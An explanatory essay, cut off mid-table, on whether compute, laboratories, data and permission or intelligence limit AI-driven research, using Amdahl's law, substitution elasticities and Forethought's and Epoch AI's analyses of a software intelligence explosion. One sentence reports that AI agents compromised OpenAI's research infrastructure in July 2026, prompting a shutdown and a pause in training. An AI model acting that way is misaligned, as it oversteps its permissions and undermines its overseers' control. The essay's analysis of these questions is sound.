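# What limits the speed of AI-driven research: intelligence, or experiments, laboratories, data and permission?

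## What research needs besides thinking

In AI-driven research, AI systems do part of the scientific or technical work that human researchers used to do alone, including reading the literature, proposing ideas, writing code, planning experiments and interpreting the results. Companies that build AI have taken this furthest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every workday of human labour. Biologists and chemists use AI systems too, but their work also requires a laboratory.

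Cognitive labour is the thinking, coding and planning that people or machines do. Research also needs computers to test ideas on, laboratory time, data and permission to proceed, none of which cognitive labour directly supplies. How much does the speed of research depend on cognitive labour, and how much on these other inputs?

What limits the speed of AI-driven research matters to anyone who wants to oversee it. If the main limits are outside inputs, such as chips or a committee's approval, smarter AI speeds research up only modestly, and a government or company board can influence the pace by controlling those inputs. If the main limit is intelligence, research could advance too fast for them to oversee.

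### A machine-learning project by the clock

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to catalogue an AI researcher's job, lists more than sixty tasks. This section divides the job into six broader steps: having an idea, designing a test, running it, measuring the outcome, checking the work and getting approval to use it.

Suppose a team wants to make language models safer by changing how they learn, roughly the project in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026). Coming up with an idea takes little besides reading and argument. Designing the training method already requires computers, because developers usually choose between methods by trying them on small, cheap models. The results can be hard to use, because small models score no better than chance on some tests and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger,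 Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe benchmarks they built largely to get around this problem while developing a family of open language models.

The safety team then had to wait for training data, which took three to five days to generate for each size of model on the team's own hardware. A version of the pipeline that called Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, took one to two days, limited by the provider's cap on requests rather than by the team's chips. Some training runs were short. One run of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, finished in about an hour and a half. But together, the project's runs occupied a workstation with four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for roughly 15 days.

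Larger models take longer to train even with far more hardware. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pretraining, where the model learns from a huge body of text, and two shorter stages that follow it took about 47 of those days. Post-training, where developers shape the model's behaviour and repeat each stage with different settings, took the other nine. The 56 days include crashes and restarts but almost no time spent devising methods, because the team had already chosen its recipe. A cleverer engineer might have saved some days by preventing crashes or speeding up the code, but would still have had to train the model.

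Measurement takes more machine time, and people have to check the work. *When AI builds itself* reports that human review of code became a new bottleneck at Anthropic once AI systems were writing most of the code. Approval is formally the last step, but it can interrupt any stage. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service on which its training ran after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened the controls. The researchers working on those models had ideas and chips throughout, but lacked clearance to proceed.

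### A biology project by the clock

Suppose a geneticist suspects that a certain gene protects against a disease of old age. Coming up with the idea may take an afternoon, but testing it against patients' genomes requires access to protected records, and getting approval takes many months. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists this among many other delays. An animal-care committee has to approve any work on mice before it begins. If the mouse strain or the tissue comes from another university, lawyers on both sides negotiate a transfer agreement.

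An experiment in mice requires breeding animals with the right genotype, which takes many months, and some disease models give no meaningful reading until the animals have aged. Samples then go to a shared facility with a waiting list for its sequencing machines. Checking a result often means repeating the experiment, since experiments fail and protocols need adjusting, and a repeat with new animals means waiting again for them to be bred and, in some models, to age. A study in people would need approval from a separate ethics board.

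AI could improve this project by, for example, picking a better gene or designing a test that works the first time. But as long as the project needs aged mice, the team has to wait for them to age.

### Four external limits

The waits in these two projects come from four external limits, meaning limits on research speed other than thinking. *Experiment compute* is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. *Laboratory throughput* is the number of physical experiments a laboratory can complete in a given time. *Data* includes both the text and code that models learn from and the patient records and measurements that scientists analyse. *Permission* covers every decision that somebody else must make before work goes ahead, from an ethics committee's vote to a company's security review.

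These inputs overlap in practice. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026, so a refusal of permission can cause a shortage of computing power. At any given moment, the binding limit is the input whose increase would speed research most. That input can be cognitive labour, as in a laboratory with idle machines and no good ideas.

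More equipment shortens some waits but not others. If a university buys a second sequencer, the queue for sequencing shrinks, but cell cultures take just as long to grow. Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that computing has the same problem. Experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some computations need the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening any single experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because improvements have to go through several rounds of finding, building and testing.

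### Three uses for the same chips

"Compute" can mean several things in this debate, since AI companies use similar hardware for different purposes. Cunningham and colleagues give each use its own letter in their model. Experiment compute (E) is used to test research ideas, training compute (T) to produce the final model that the company releases, and inference compute (K) to run existing models, including AI systems working as researchers.

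Public discussion of what a model cost to train usually concerns T, which is a small part of research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the estimated cost of final runs with total research-and-development compute spending at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The last two are smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. Most of the remaining spending at the three companies went to exploration, including trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars. They also measure money, which probably overstates the share of computation that goes to experiments, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs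 do. Even so, the gap is large enough that T is a poor guide to how much experimenting a company can do.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program can save no more than the time that part takes to run. The same limit applies to a research project, where faster thinking can save only the time spent thinking.

Imagine a project of ten weeks, six of them thinking and four of them waiting for machines, mice or signatures. An AI system makes the thinking ten times faster. Six weeks shrink to 0.6, the four weeks of waiting stay, and the project takes 4.6 weeks. Tenfold thinking has bought a project that runs about 2.2 times as fast. Thinking a hundred times faster brings the total to 4.06 weeks, and no speed of thought brings it below four. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times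 faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.6 the ceiling is 2.5.

The rule also shows that shortening a wait saves a larger share of a project's time as thinking gets faster. At the original thinking speed, cutting the four weeks of waiting to two would have shortened the project by a fifth, from ten weeks to eight. Once the thinking is ten times faster, the same cut shortens it by more than two fifths, from 4.6 weeks to 2.6. Anthropic applies the rule to its own organisation and then to the outside world, where no amount of intelligence can reveal early how a drug affects people who take it for decades.

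The weakness of Amdahl's law as a guide to research is that it treats the four weeks as fixed. A better thinker may learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, or see that one of the experiments was pointless. Much of the disagreement is about whether better thinking would shorten the four weeks, and economists have a standard way of expressing that question.

### Substitutes and complements

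Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, as with two brands of computer chip. They are complements when each is of little use without the other. For example, a laboratory with only one microscope will not get twice as many images by hiring a second microscopist.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), puts a number on this. When the price of compute relative to labour rises by 1 percent, a laboratory that minimises its costs lowers its ratio of compute to labour by about σ percent. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. Economists often assume that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs, which leads to the constant-elasticity formula:

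R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is the speed of research, L is cognitive labour and E is experiment compute (in a laboratory science, E could stand for throughput). The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters relative to compute. The parameter ρ (rho) expresses σ in a form that suits the algebra, and negative values mean that labour and compute are complements. Setting today's L and E to 1 makes today's R 1 as well, so R is a multiple of the present speed.

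*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this formula to AI research. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because AI is improving AI software, with no additional hardware. In the formula, this means L grows without limit while E stays at 1.

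If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so labour's term drops out and leaves (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, this equals 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7. Unlimited thinkers of unlimited ability would therefore make research at most 5.7 times faster with today's experiment compute. With ρ = −0.2, the exponent is 5 and the cap is 32.

As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas form, which carries the names of the two researchers who popularised it:

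R = L^a × E^(1−a)

In this case, speed has no upper limit. With equal exponents, it grows as the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the speed, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the speed. The table compares the three cases, with a = 0.5 and experiment compute held at today's level.

| Cognitive labour (today = 1) | Speed if ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | Speed if ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | Speed if Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
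|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No cap |

At ten times the cognitive labour (the top row), the three cases are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, even though one has a ceiling of 5.7 and another has no ceiling. They separate only at amounts of labour that no laboratory has had, so the matter is hard to settle by observation.

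Amdahl's law is a special case of the constant-elasticity formula. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes 1/(a/L + (1 − a)/E), which gives the 2.2 of the ten-week project when a = 0.6, L = 10 and E = 1. So someone who reasons from fixed waiting times is in effect assuming σ = 0.5, a stronger complementarity than in either of the capped cases in the table.

The weight a also matters, and more than most discussions suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the Cobb-Douglas form for cognitive and physical inputs to research. It sets the exponent on cognitive labour at 0.7 because wages make up about 70 percent of American research spending. With that exponent, ten times the labour yields five times the research effort, compared with 3.2 times at an exponent of 0.5. Using a weight of 0.7 in the constant-elasticity formula with ρ = −0.4 raises the cap from 5.7 to about 20.

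This kind of cap on research speed is proportional to experiment compute, E, so doubling E doubles the cap. In a laboratory already close to the cap, the speed of progress would rise in proportion to E, and further gains in intelligence would add almost nothing.

The right value of ρ for AI research is unknown. An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to about −0.4, and Forethought favours a value between −0.2 and 0. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) obtained a σ of either 2.58 or about −0.1, depending on how they specified the compute input. The formula itself may also be unreliable here. Economists tend to fit it where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, as Forethought notes, but the lower rows of the table apply it across several orders of magnitude.

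### Thinking runs on hardware too

"Unlimited labour" is a mathematical simplification, since an AI researcher is a program that needs chips to run. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

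Thinking and experimenting therefore compete for chips. A chip that is running an AI researcher is not running experiments, so a company with a fixed stock of hardware can raise L only by lowering E, unless its software improves so that models do more cognitive labour on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accordingly defines the AI's contribution to research as the physical compute assigned to it, scaled by the current level of efficiency. Adding more AI researchers also has diminishing value. Trammell notes that copies of one model share its biases, and that a million AI researchers are useful only insofar as they can avoid repeating one another's work.

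How companies divide their research budgets between running AI researchers and running experiments would be good evidence of which they find scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on the share spent on inference, that is, on running the AI researchers, and found none.

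## The case that experiments and institutions set the pace

Many machine-learning researchers and economists doubt that adding a very large number of AI systems doing research would speed it up in proportion. They expect these systems to spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, for factories to deliver chips, or for organisations to change how they work. On this view, AI may eventually transform research, but people will have years of warning.

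### Methods have to be run

Machine-learning researchers mostly choose between methods by trying them, and each trial takes computing power however clever the idea was.

If AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays fixed, sceptics expect progress to speed up and then slow down again, according to a Forethought research note that itself leans towards the opposite view. On this view, progress speeds up at first because the new researchers fix faulty experiments and drop pointless ones. Once every experiment is about as good as it can be, more researchers add little. Meanwhile, each discovery uses up an easy idea, so the next one takes more experiments.

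Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each researcher imagined a company that had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies. The copies had that employee's skills and thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times the cognitive labour. Computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had extra chips to run the copies.

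The researchers estimated how much faster a large project of their own would have gone, and how soon the company would make progress that would otherwise have taken several years. The table converts their answers into multiples of normal speed.

| Researcher | Own past project | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 (30 years) |
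| 2 | 2 to 10 | – | – | 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | – | – | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

Forethought puts the range at 2 to 20 times, a small gain from 900 times the labour. Most of the five said the main reason was how long experiments take to run. One said that computing power was already the bottleneck, with a backlog of experiments. Another listed many parts of training that AI researchers could improve, from the network's design to the choice of data, but each improvement would still need a test.

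The researchers expected fast AI programmers to help small experiments more than large ones. Most of the time in a small experiment goes to coding, which these programmers would nearly eliminate. A large experiment spends most of its time running, and its bugs have usually already been found at a smaller scale.

Small experiments can't always replace large ones, though. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team testing it on those models could have rejected a useful method. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) makes the same point about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

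The interviewees disagreed widely about how much more a given amount of compute could yield with better thinking. Researcher 5 expected a 5 percent gain from allocating people and chips more sensibly, while Researcher 3 expected a gain of 10 to 100 times. One of the five thought competent people already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case an AI with better judgement could pick more of the valuable ones.

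The constant-elasticity formula can roughly convert these answers into ceilings on research speed. With equal weights on labour and compute, 900 times the labour doubles the speed of research if σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 30 if σ is 1. An answer of 2 therefore implies a ceiling that the imagined company has almost reached. An answer of 20 implies a σ of about 0.93 and a ceiling near 20,000, which is too high to matter in practice.

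The estimates of how the speed-up would change over time don't settle the question either. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up at first and only about threefold over the longer period, which fits the sceptics' account, but Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own professional contacts. Forethought considers the five most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so it is more striking that most of them named compute as the constraint. But they were guessing about a hypothetical workforce in early 2024, before AI agents did much of the coding at their companies. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners took the compute limit seriously, but weak evidence of how high it is.

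### When every step is necessary

Economists reach a similar conclusion by looking at the whole economy. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for the seals. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, applies it to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) and calls the steps that hold back everything else "weak links".

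Computers are Jones's main example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix the computer should invert and which hypothesis to test. American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

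Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, gives some of the arithmetic. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it free would help but could not produce unlimited growth. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 percent.

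That small figure depends on a strong assumption about how poorly one input replaces another. If the calculation assumes unlimited cognitive labour, 19 percent corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2 in the constant-elasticity formula. With a σ of about 0.7, as in American manufacturing, unlimited cognitive labour would multiply output by about five.

Jones's computer example shows that a process can stall at a human step, but choosing a matrix or a hypothesis is thinking, which a better AI system could take over. The example therefore does not show that AI-driven research will stall at experiments or institutions. It would show that only if the weak link were something thinking cannot supply, such as a chip factory or a year of observations on ageing mice.

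Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into a model of the economy. They use the same kind of formula as before, but with many tasks in place of two inputs:

Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Y is total output, and each numbered Y is the output of one task. If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Within a single task, however, machines and people are perfect substitutes. Firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people, and after that the task improves as fast as machines do.

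The historical half of the paper supports the weak-link account. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost about 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. Better machines on the old tasks would have achieved little while people still did the rest. For the estimate, Jones and Tonetti relied on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

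Their simulations show growth rising slowly, with no permanent limit. As Jones put it in a February 2026 talk, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" If automation continues as it has in American business generally, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes head towards infinity around 2060. In both cases automation helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

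In the model, growth stays unremarkable for decades before it explodes, so the long record of 2 percent growth is weaker evidence against a future explosion than it looks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the timing. In the faster simulation, the economy grows by 13 percent a year in 2040, but the blog's author expects at least 30 percent because they think automation will come sooner.

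In Jones and Tonetti's economy, people keep building machines and extending them to new tasks. In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, the stock of chips is fixed by definition. A shortage of compute for experiments could therefore impose a hard ceiling on an AI company that improves only its software, until it got more chips. Several of Forethought's interviewees expected a company with abundant AI labour to use some of it to earn money for hardware or design better chips.

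Jones warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying its benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link. For example, an AI system with superhuman programming skills could help someone hack a virology laboratory long before AI could run such a laboratory.

### Institutions change at their own speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mainly on what happens after someone invents a method. Their 2025 essay and later newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, start from the observation that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the long chain of events between a better model and a changed society to take decades.

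In a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan lists speed limits at stages from invention to adoption. Inventors of methods tend to crowd onto the same few ideas. Companies then have to turn a capable method into a reliable product, and a system that usually succeeds may still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Users need time to learn a new tool, and safety requirements slow its use in risky settings. Organisations, laws and social norms also have to adapt.

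Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took a generation.

The argument is persuasive about medicine or manufacturing, where many people have to act before a discovery is put to use. It applies less directly to AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their thesis would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, which allows for capabilities to advance much faster than their effects on society. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research as soon as its staff trust it, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it.

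Slow adoption could still hold back AI research by restricting data. Narayanan argues that AI systems have learned what they can from the internet and now must learn by doing. If that is right, developers need people to use AI in real workplaces before they can collect the experience that trains the next model. One of Forethought's interviewees made a similar point about robotics, where real-world data arrives very slowly compared with the thinking available to analyse it. This researcher suggested that the best use of abundant thinking might be to build laboratories that produce physical results faster.

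Most institutional limits last only as long as people maintain them, unlike a shortage of chips. A legislature can repeal a rule, and a company that fears a competitor can shorten its safety review. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They write that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and *should be*, external to those systems, so their essay is a recommendation as well as a forecast.

### Erdil and Barnett on AI research

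Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett apply the economists' reasoning to AI companies in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an Epoch AI essay from early 2025. They argue against a "software-only singularity", another name for a software intelligence explosion. They write that one would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to software progress. But they think progress also needs data from experiments, and that the two inputs are complements.

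They offer three pieces of evidence. First, among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest gains in efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters, although, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show how well thinking could replace it. Second, they cite the σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Third, they point out that software libraries and laboratory equipment have been automating parts of research for decades without setting off an explosion. This is what we would expect if weak links limit progress, but also if the explosion begins when AI can do a researcher's whole job.

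The essay's boldest claim is that a σ of 0.7 would make a software-only singularity stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. The constant-elasticity formula does not give that result by itself, because it limits the speed of progress, here to about six times today's, but not the total gain. At six times the speed, software that normally becomes three times as efficient in a year would become 3⁶, or 729, times as efficient within that year. The gain would stay below tenfold only if new ideas very quickly became harder to find.

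Still, a ceiling of six would be too low for a software intelligence explosion, which Forethought's working definition sets at a gain of at least 100,000 times in under a year. Starting from a threefold yearly gain, and ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas, that would take a little over ten times today's speed. But the ceiling is uncertain. Forethought reports that estimates of σ from other parts of the economy put it anywhere from 2 to about 100, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI companies fall on opposite sides of 1. Erdil and Barnett concede that the evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of 1 or more. Their view that a software-only singularity is unlikely by default is a judgement about where the burden of proof lies.

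Erdil and Barnett also argue that reasoning is only part of a scientist's job. They went through 14 tasks in an official American description of medical scientists' work and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, only one of which was among the five most important. Most of the other eight involve handling samples, using equipment or directing studies. In their view, by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over many routine jobs.

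They also think research usually gets too much credit for economic growth. They estimate that formal research and development has added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth since 1988, while output per hour of labour has risen by about 1.9 percent a year. They therefore expect AI to speed up even science and medicine mainly by automating ordinary work, including building the infrastructure that experiments need.

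### Forecasts that could fail

By late 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo published by Patel, Erdil gave a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years. Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil described the event as a fixed pool of compute yielding something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal speed, which equals the highest of the interview estimates.

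Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil defended a forecast of roughly 30 years for AI to do everything a remote worker can. The two forecasts may not cover exactly the same work, but the expected date has moved about 15 years earlier in 19 months. Erdil still thinks the evidence for a software-only singularity is thin, but the change suggests that Erdil previously gave too much weight to the obstacles.

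Some of this can be tested in the coming year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and its arrival would refute Erdil's position. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI could do both, that would confirm rapid progress in general skills but provide little evidence about whether compute limits research.

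The 2025 essay also predicts that waves of automation will disrupt ordinary jobs before AI produces explosive technological progress, and that larger stocks of computing hardware will drive most AI progress along the way. The prediction would fail if AI took over all AI research while humans still did most office work. The growth of agent work at OpenAI is only weak evidence against it, because Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation.

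The most direct test of the compute argument would be a company whose cognitive labour grew a thousandfold while its experiment compute stayed flat. If σ is near 0.7, as in manufacturing, the company's software progress should level off at around five times the old speed. A sustained thirtyfold speed-up would show that the manufacturing figure does not apply to AI research. AI companies have so far increased experiment compute and AI labour together, so their faster progress could come from either.

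## The case that intelligence sets the pace

The main argument that intelligence sets the pace is that better researchers could do more with the chips they already have. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, makes this argument in the most detail. He accepts that AI research needs experiments and that a shortage of compute may eventually hold it back, but he expects this to happen late. If the maximum speed of research is 30 or 100 times today's, AI systems could become far more capable than people before research got near that limit.

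### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers want compute for the experimental results it produces, and a better researcher can get more useful results from each chip. AI researchers could look for bugs and design flaws before a run starts, think harder about which experiments are worth running, and compare each result with all the earlier ones. They could also watch every run constantly and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

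Suppose half of a company's runs are wasted, and the other half could stop at the midpoint without losing anything. Fixing both problems would give the company four times as many useful results from the same chips. But it could make each saving only once, so sceptics expect the gains from better experiments to run out.

Small training runs might save more compute. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers could routinely do this, the compute for one large experiment could run a thousand small ones. However, OpenAI was predicting how a known training method would perform at a larger scale, which is easier than telling from small models whether a new method will beat an old one.

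Davidson gives more weight to software efficiency. When a company doubles the efficiency of its training methods, it can train a model of a given capability with half the compute, and run twice as many experiments at that level. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of experiments would therefore grow along with cognitive labour, even without new chips. The formula's ceiling applies only while the second input stays fixed, so if that input is the number of experiments, each improvement in software raises the ceiling.

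A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, those close in size to the largest training runs. If the company uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that progress can continue without more of these experiments, but weaker evidence that it could become many times faster, because the number of researchers and total compute both rose over the same decade and may have made up for the loss.

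Some improvements need few large experiments. Developers can refine a finished model with a short round of extra training, write better prompts for it, or build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Davidson contrasts this with the economists' weak links, because a company needs only one route to better AI and can switch to whichever uses the least compute. The argument would fail if every remaining route needed large runs.

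### Why factories may be a poor guide

The low ceilings on research speed come from estimates for other industries, mainly manufacturing, and Davidson gives several reasons to distrust them. Economists usually estimate what happens to output within a year or so when the mix of workers and machines changes, but they find that labour and capital replace each other more easily over longer periods. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms eventually invent production methods to suit whatever they have plenty of.

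If that is right, an AI company that suddenly had many more AI researchers might gain little at first and much more after reorganising its work. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could manage the reorganisation in days or weeks. But they would probably also have to test new ways of doing research, which would take machine time.

A factory also has fewer ways to use extra thought than an AI company does. The managers of a washing-machine factory cannot learn much by making tiny washing machines, and would gain less from optimising every step.

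Davidson then works backwards from the ceilings on speed. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company today, Davidson finds it implausible that they would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and doubts that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. This is the main reason for putting ρ between −0.2 and 0. The range therefore rests on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, about a maximum speed that nobody has measured. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

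In the extreme case, a company with enough AI researchers could replace an experiment with thought by having them work through the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. Since AI researchers run on chips, they would presumably use far more compute than the experiment they replaced.

The two ends of Davidson's range for ρ give speeds that differ threefold once cognitive labour reaches a thousand times today's level, so the exact value matters well before the roughly 100,000-fold growth at which it is supposed to start mattering much. Davidson defends the idea that a software intelligence explosion could happen despite compute bottlenecks, but puts the chance at only 10 to 40 percent.

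### A world with one slow researcher

In a comment under Davidson's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection to the low ceilings. The calculation sets today's labour and compute to 1 and gives them equal weight, which assumes that they are in balance now. Greenblatt asked why that would be true at present in particular.

The formula can give a limit on research speed that is too low. If the world had all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, with the ability of a typical employee but a tenth of the thinking speed, an economist could set Bob's labour to 1 and use the manufacturing value of ρ. The economist would conclude that unlimited superintelligent researchers would work at most about six times as fast as Bob. But today's AI companies, with thousands of ordinary researchers, are obviously more than six times as fast. The same mistake is possible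 with compute. If today's researchers had only a single abacus, the formula would imply that unlimited computing power could speed up AI research only about sixfold.

Davidson replied that people in these worlds would know what they were short of. Bob would have more chips than he could use, so nobody would give labour and compute equal weight. In the real world, companies pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that both are scarce.

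That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it implies a remarkable, though possible, coincidence. Suppose a company has 4,000 researchers, so that Bob supplies a forty-thousandth of its cognitive labour. With equal weights today and the manufacturing value of ρ, the formula puts Bob's speed at about one seven-thousandth of the company's. Adding labour would then have raised the speed of research 7,000-fold so far, but could raise it less than sixfold from here.

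Greenblatt also appealed to history, estimating that experiment compute grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012. The human labour going into leading AI systems grew 1,000- or 10,000-fold, and perhaps only 100-fold after allowing for duplicated effort. If the two inputs were strong complements, such unequal growth should have left one of them nearly useless at some point.

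With equal weights today and the manufacturing value of ρ, the formula implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that a thousandfold increase in labour would have sped up research by only about 2 percent. That is hard to believe, given that a few people with a good idea could produce AlexNet. Strong complementarity also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, and Greenblatt thought they clearly had not.

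Davidson found the historical argument against the simple formula compelling and became more confident that ρ was above −0.2. The argument is weaker if the formula counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Davidson guessed that the number of these experiments had fallen slightly over the past decade, while effective labour had grown about tenfold. Even the manufacturing value of ρ is compatible with changes that small, and companies would have to spend more on compute just to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments. Davidson used the lack of growth in these experiments against the sceptics, but it also weakens Greenblatt's argument against their formula. The estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* conflict because they differ in which of the two measures they use.

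### Faster and better thinkers

Greenblatt developed the argument further with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI. Their paper, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing but very different workforces.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to think and work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
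| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | Everyone world-class |

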